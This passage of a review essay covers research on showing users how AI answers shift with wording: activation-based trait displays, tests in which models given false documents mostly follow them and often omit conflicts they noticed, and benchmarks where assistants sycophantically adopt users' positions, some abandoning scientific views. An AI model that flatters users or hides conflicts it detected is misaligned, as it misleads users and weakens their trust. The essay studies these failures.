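Participants who had several descriptions cited a difference between the descriptions for about 95% of the claims they flagged. This led to some mistakes, as when one participant flagged a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it. A display of stances could mislead people in the same way if it marked an argument that appears in only one answer as a contradiction.

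Two other studies suggest that seeing inconsistencies can help people. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people read several AI-generated texts when some contain errors. According to a summary of the paper, inconsistent texts lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information, and the benefit was greatest for people who read two passages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2025), people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Both studies concern information that can be right or wrong, whereas a reader who sees two opposite answers to a contested question learns that the model is unreliable but not which answer to accept.

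*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested a simpler display that showed only sampling variation. Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question and saw a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers to the same prompt, and another ten with similar sentences marked in matching colours. The researchers found no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed. With so few participants, and only four or five per question, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

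The interviews are more useful because they show how differently people interpret the same kind of display. One participant, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew. A third, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted the model more with ten answers because they could always find something to approve of. The danger with contested questions is that a user could take a display of both sides as permission to pick the one they already prefer.

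Other participants treated agreement as proof. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if the wrong answer is more common than the right one, and their logic puzzle provides an example. Keira is the oldest in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Of the ten answers the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira. Two of those eight then say that Clarissa has an elder brother, contradicting their first sentence. A display that counted only the opening statements would report 80% agreement on the wrong answer.

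### What a five-wording check would show

Suppose a user asks whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The software writes four more versions of the question and collects one answer to each. The last column shows the results it would get if it asked each version 20 times, assuming the same support rates as the worked example in the first section.

| Wording | One answer | Supportive answers out of 20 |
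|---|---|---|
| Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre? | Support | 19 |
| Should drivers pay a charge to enter the city centre? | Support | 18 |
| Do you think the city should charge drivers to enter the centre? | Support | 19 |
| Should the city make drivers pay to enter the centre? | Oppose | 8 |
| In your view, should the city charge drivers to enter the centre? | Support | 18 |

A useful display would show the user that the model supported the charge in four of five wordings and opposed it when the question was whether to "make drivers pay". It should show the wordings in full so the user can judge whether they mean the same thing. Some people would say that "make" suggests coercion, and so changes the framing of the question instead of just paraphrasing it. The display should also link to the answers, because two answers with opposite conclusions may agree about most of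 the facts.

With these support rates, a check with one answer per wording gives four supportive answers and one opposed only 53% of the time. In another 29% of cases all five answers are supportive, and the user, seeing complete agreement, might trust the answer more than before. Most of the remaining cases give three supportive answers and two opposed.

A user can conclude from a four-to-one split that the model sometimes gives the other answer, but not that the wording is responsible. In 18% of these splits, the dissenting answer comes from one of the four wordings under which the model nearly always supports the charge. A model that supports the charge 90% of the time under every wording would also produce a four-to-one split in 33% of checks.

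Twenty answers per wording would mostly settle whether the difference is due to chance, since a gap between 8 and 18 or 19 out of 20 is very unlikely to be. That takes 100 answers instead of five, which is expensive for a provider with millions of users, and a person or program still has to classify each answer's stance. A product could save money by running the larger check only when the first five answers conflict, but in this example it would then miss the problem 29% of the time. It could also run the check only for questions whose answers users are likely to act on.

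The summary could also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the descriptions into separate claims and group the ones about the same thing. A model doing this for political answers could miss a reversal or report one between two compatible statements. Such errors would probably be fairly common, since reversal rates for free-text answers depend heavily on which model judges the answers.

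### Displaying measurements from inside the model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and some directions in these lists correspond to recognisable traits. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used these directions to build a chat interface at MIT that shows how strongly Llama 3.1 8B expresses six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

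To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, they had the model answer 40 questions under five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for sycophancy and the other for honesty. A second model discarded responses that didn't show the intended behaviour. Karny and colleagues averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a vector $\mathbf{v}$. When a user sends a message, the interface takes the activation $\mathbf{a}$ at the last token of the message and calculates

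$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}.$$

The score measures how far the activation points in the direction of the trait, in units of the vector's length. The researchers then rescaled it so that traits could be compared. The score uses the user's message and not the reply, so the display can update before the model starts to write, with little added computation.

The researchers checked the scores against system prompts that requested each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the scores closely followed the requested level for every trait ($R^2$ of at least 0.90). They also simulated conversations in which users tried to elicit each trait. In a standard assistant, messages meant to elicit empathy raised its score by 0.66, but those meant to elicit sycophancy raised its score by only 0.06, the smallest change among the six traits. This is a significant weakness because sycophancy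 is the trait that matters most for changes of stance. Either the messages failed to make the model sycophantic, or they succeeded and the score barely changed.

#### The experiment with 246 participants

Each participant had two ten-minute conversations, one with a standard assistant and one with a chatbot that would play any role. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people saw only a list of trait definitions, 85 saw a chart calculated once from the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message. The last group also saw a graph of each trait over time and a notice showing which trait had changed most.

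Participants read the system prompt and predicted the chatbot's traits before chatting, then rated them again afterwards. The researchers put the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error as

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}.$$

Someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. Someone who is exactly right on five traits and off by 1.2 on the sixth has almost the same error, 0.49. The main analysis used the average score for each trait over the whole conversation.

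People with either chart made smaller errors than the control group (d = −0.36), and people with the changing chart made smaller errors than those with the fixed one (d = −0.32). Here, d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A d of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a chart would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the charts had no benefit. The changing chart had no significant advantage when the researchers compared ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation.

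By the end of the study, the control group reported that they felt more able to predict the model (up 0.41 points on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more (up 0.27 points). The groups with charts showed no such increase in confidence. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays temper overconfidence. This is plausible, but the control group's rise in confidence was only just significant (p = 0.046), and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

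#### Reading the chart and judging the model

A larger problem is that the experiment used the displayed scores as the correct answers. This gave people who could see a chart an advantage over people who couldn't, even if the chart was entirely wrong about the replies. Karny and colleagues respond that participants had to combine the readings from a whole conversation rather than copy one. That makes the task harder, but it still tests how well people read the chart.

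One participant with the changing chart asked the chatbot for advice on making friends. The participant ignored the display and rated the replies as maximally empathetic, although the empathy score had been negative after every message. Karny and colleagues count this rating as a large error, though they acknowledge that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. No independent reader rated the replies, so the participant may have been right and the chart wrong.

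The same doubt applies to the finding that people judge models poorly without help. In the first conversation, ten minutes of chatting did not bring participants' ratings closer to the scores. Participants may have misjudged the model, or the scores may not match what people mean by words such as "empathetic". Having other people rate the transcripts would help separate these explanations.

The experiment did not measure opinions or use paraphrases. A model could support euthanasia under one wording and oppose it under another while all six traits stayed the same. Showing that reversal would require finding a direction in the model's activations for support and opposition on the topic, then comparing separate conversations. The study did not attempt this. The method also needs access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. For ChatGPT or Claude, only the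 provider could build such a display, and users would have to trust that it was accurate.

### Having the model disclose its position or doubts

A simpler option is to have the model include in its answer an explicit statement of its position, a confidence level, or a warning that its sources conflict with what it learned in training. This requires no extra answers or access to activations, but the model must detect the problem and report it.

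Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, used false documents to test both steps on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They started with 150 exam questions on health, psychology and economics and kept 86 that all five models could reliably answer. For each of these questions, another model then wrote a document that presented a wrong answer as true.

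In the first experiment, the models were given the false document, answered the multiple-choice question and briefly justified their answer. In most cases they chose the document's answer, although they had answered correctly without it. Across these documents and two older sets of false documents, only about a third of the justifications pointed out the conflict. The models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged it and followed the document anyway.

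Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen also mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their intermediate reasoning than in their justifications. Chat products often hide this reasoning, so users would not learn of a conflict the model had already identified. Claude flagged more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning, so showing users the reasoning would not solve the problem for every model.

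The second experiment embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Compliance rose with plausibility, from roughly 80% to almost 100%, almost entirely because Sonnet refused fewer requests. The other models carried out nearly all the requests regardless. GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the claim, which may be more useful than a refusal to someone who needs the leaflet.

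The link with plausibility is partly a result of how plausibility was measured. The five models themselves rated how plausible each document was, so a false claim that fooled them would get a high rating and would also be unlikely to draw a warning. The models had passed a test of the underlying knowledge, so ignorance doesn't explain the missing warnings. Ratings by human experts would show whether the models miss the errors that people would also miss. The experiment also used no system prompt. An instruction to report conflicts might have increased the flagging rate, and possibly the number of false warnings, since the models occasionally reported a conflict in correct documents.

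A change caused by wording should be even harder for a model to disclose than one caused by a false document, which gives the model two claims to compare. A model that answers one wording of a question has no record of its answers to the others, and on a contested question it may have no settled view for the answer to contradict. Beginning the answer with a statement such as "I support the charge" makes its position clear and would make a reversal in a second answer easier to spot, but it doesn't show the user that a second answer might differ.

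To disclose how much its stance varies with wording, a model would have to predict its own behaviour. In the example of the city charge, an accurate disclosure would be that about 82% of its answers across the five wordings support the charge. Researchers could test this ability by asking the model for an estimate with each answer and comparing it with the measured rate. A provider could also run the five-wording check on common questions in advance and give the model the results, so that it would report a measured rate instead of a guess.

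Confident or hesitant language is a poor substitute for such numbers. In the study of image descriptions, one participant thought a description of a graph was very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", although that image was among those whose descriptions had the most factual errors. Others treated "appears to be" as a warning, even when the caution was appropriate. Sources are more promising for factual claims, since Kim found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources. They are less helpful for detecting a stance flip, because a model can cite real sources for either side of a dispute.

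### Publishing tests, rules and version changes

Testing every question for every user is impossible, so one method is to test a fixed set and publish the results. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues released such a test in spring 2026 with their paper *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. It covers 13 assistants and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from the death penalty to vaccine safety. The code, prompts and transcripts are public, so readers can check what a model said.

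Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user for five turns, as someone who is undecided about a claim, agrees with it or disagrees with it. In half of the test, the simulated user asks for the assistant's opinion and pushes for an answer. In the other half, it argues without asking. A judge model then classifies the assistant's last reply as agreement with the claim, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. The assistant counts as sycophantic on a topic if it agrees with the claim when the user supports it and disagrees with the claim when the user opposes it.

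The median assistant showed this pattern on 50% of topics when asked directly and on 78.9% in debates. The abstract describes the increase as two to three times, but the ratio of these medians is about 1.6, and the rate more than doubled only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The differences between assistants were larger. In debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the user on 7.9% of topics and Llama 4 Maverick on 94.7%.

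Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which made two of the models tested. This is a conflict of interest, but the results don't make the company look good. Its larger model, Sabiá-4, sided with whoever was arguing on 92.1% of topics.

The sycophancy label also covers reasonable changes, such as a shift after good arguments about a wealth tax. Siding with opponents of vaccination is not reasonable, and several assistants that kept their positions on scientific topics under direct questioning gave them up in debates. In both cases the assistant is responding to the user's opinions and arguments, so the test doesn't show whether it would answer a paraphrased question differently.

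Results for a single topic also call for caution. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the judge gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time. A sycophancy label depends on two verdicts, so if each repeats at that rate independently, both would repeat in about 63% of reruns. The totals across 38 topics are more reliable because many of these errors cancel out. Running each conversation several times would make single-topic results more useful, but the test already needs 228 conversations per assistant.

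#### What providers promise and what they test

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published evaluations of political bias. OpenAI's asks the model questions about each topic with different political slants. Anthropic's, which it has released for others to run, compares responses to matched requests from opposite sides. These tests can reveal whether a model helps one side and evades the other. But slanted questions change the framing, and a request to argue the opposite case should get an opposite answer. A good score therefore means that a model treats the two sides evenly, and doesn't show whether it would give the same answer to two neutral paraphrases.

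Language models also do the grading, and the scores are averages, which can hide reversals on particular questions. Publishing results for each topic, with repeated answers and full transcripts, would let outsiders find those reversals.

OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, say their models should be balanced on contested political topics and, by default, hold back from taking sides. Users can judge answers against these published documents. If a model that should be balanced argues for one side when a word in the question is replaced with a synonym, a user can reasonably call that a fault. But the documents describe what the companies intend, not how often the models depart from it.

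Version notices could be the most practical help with shifts over time, but their usefulness currently depends on what each provider chooses to disclose. OpenAI explained its sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, but outside researchers could not find out why Grok's scores changed. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, which makes some changes visible. However, prompts don't show changes in routing or in the model itself, and few readers could predict which answers a new instruction will change.

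A better notice would report what changed in the answers. Before each update, a provider could put the same set of contested questions to the old and new versions, in several wordings and several times each, and publish the number of questions on which the usual stance changed. The provider would also need to test the old version twice, to show how much of the difference is due to chance. In June 2023, such a notice could have included the fact that GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey had changed far more since March than chance would explain.
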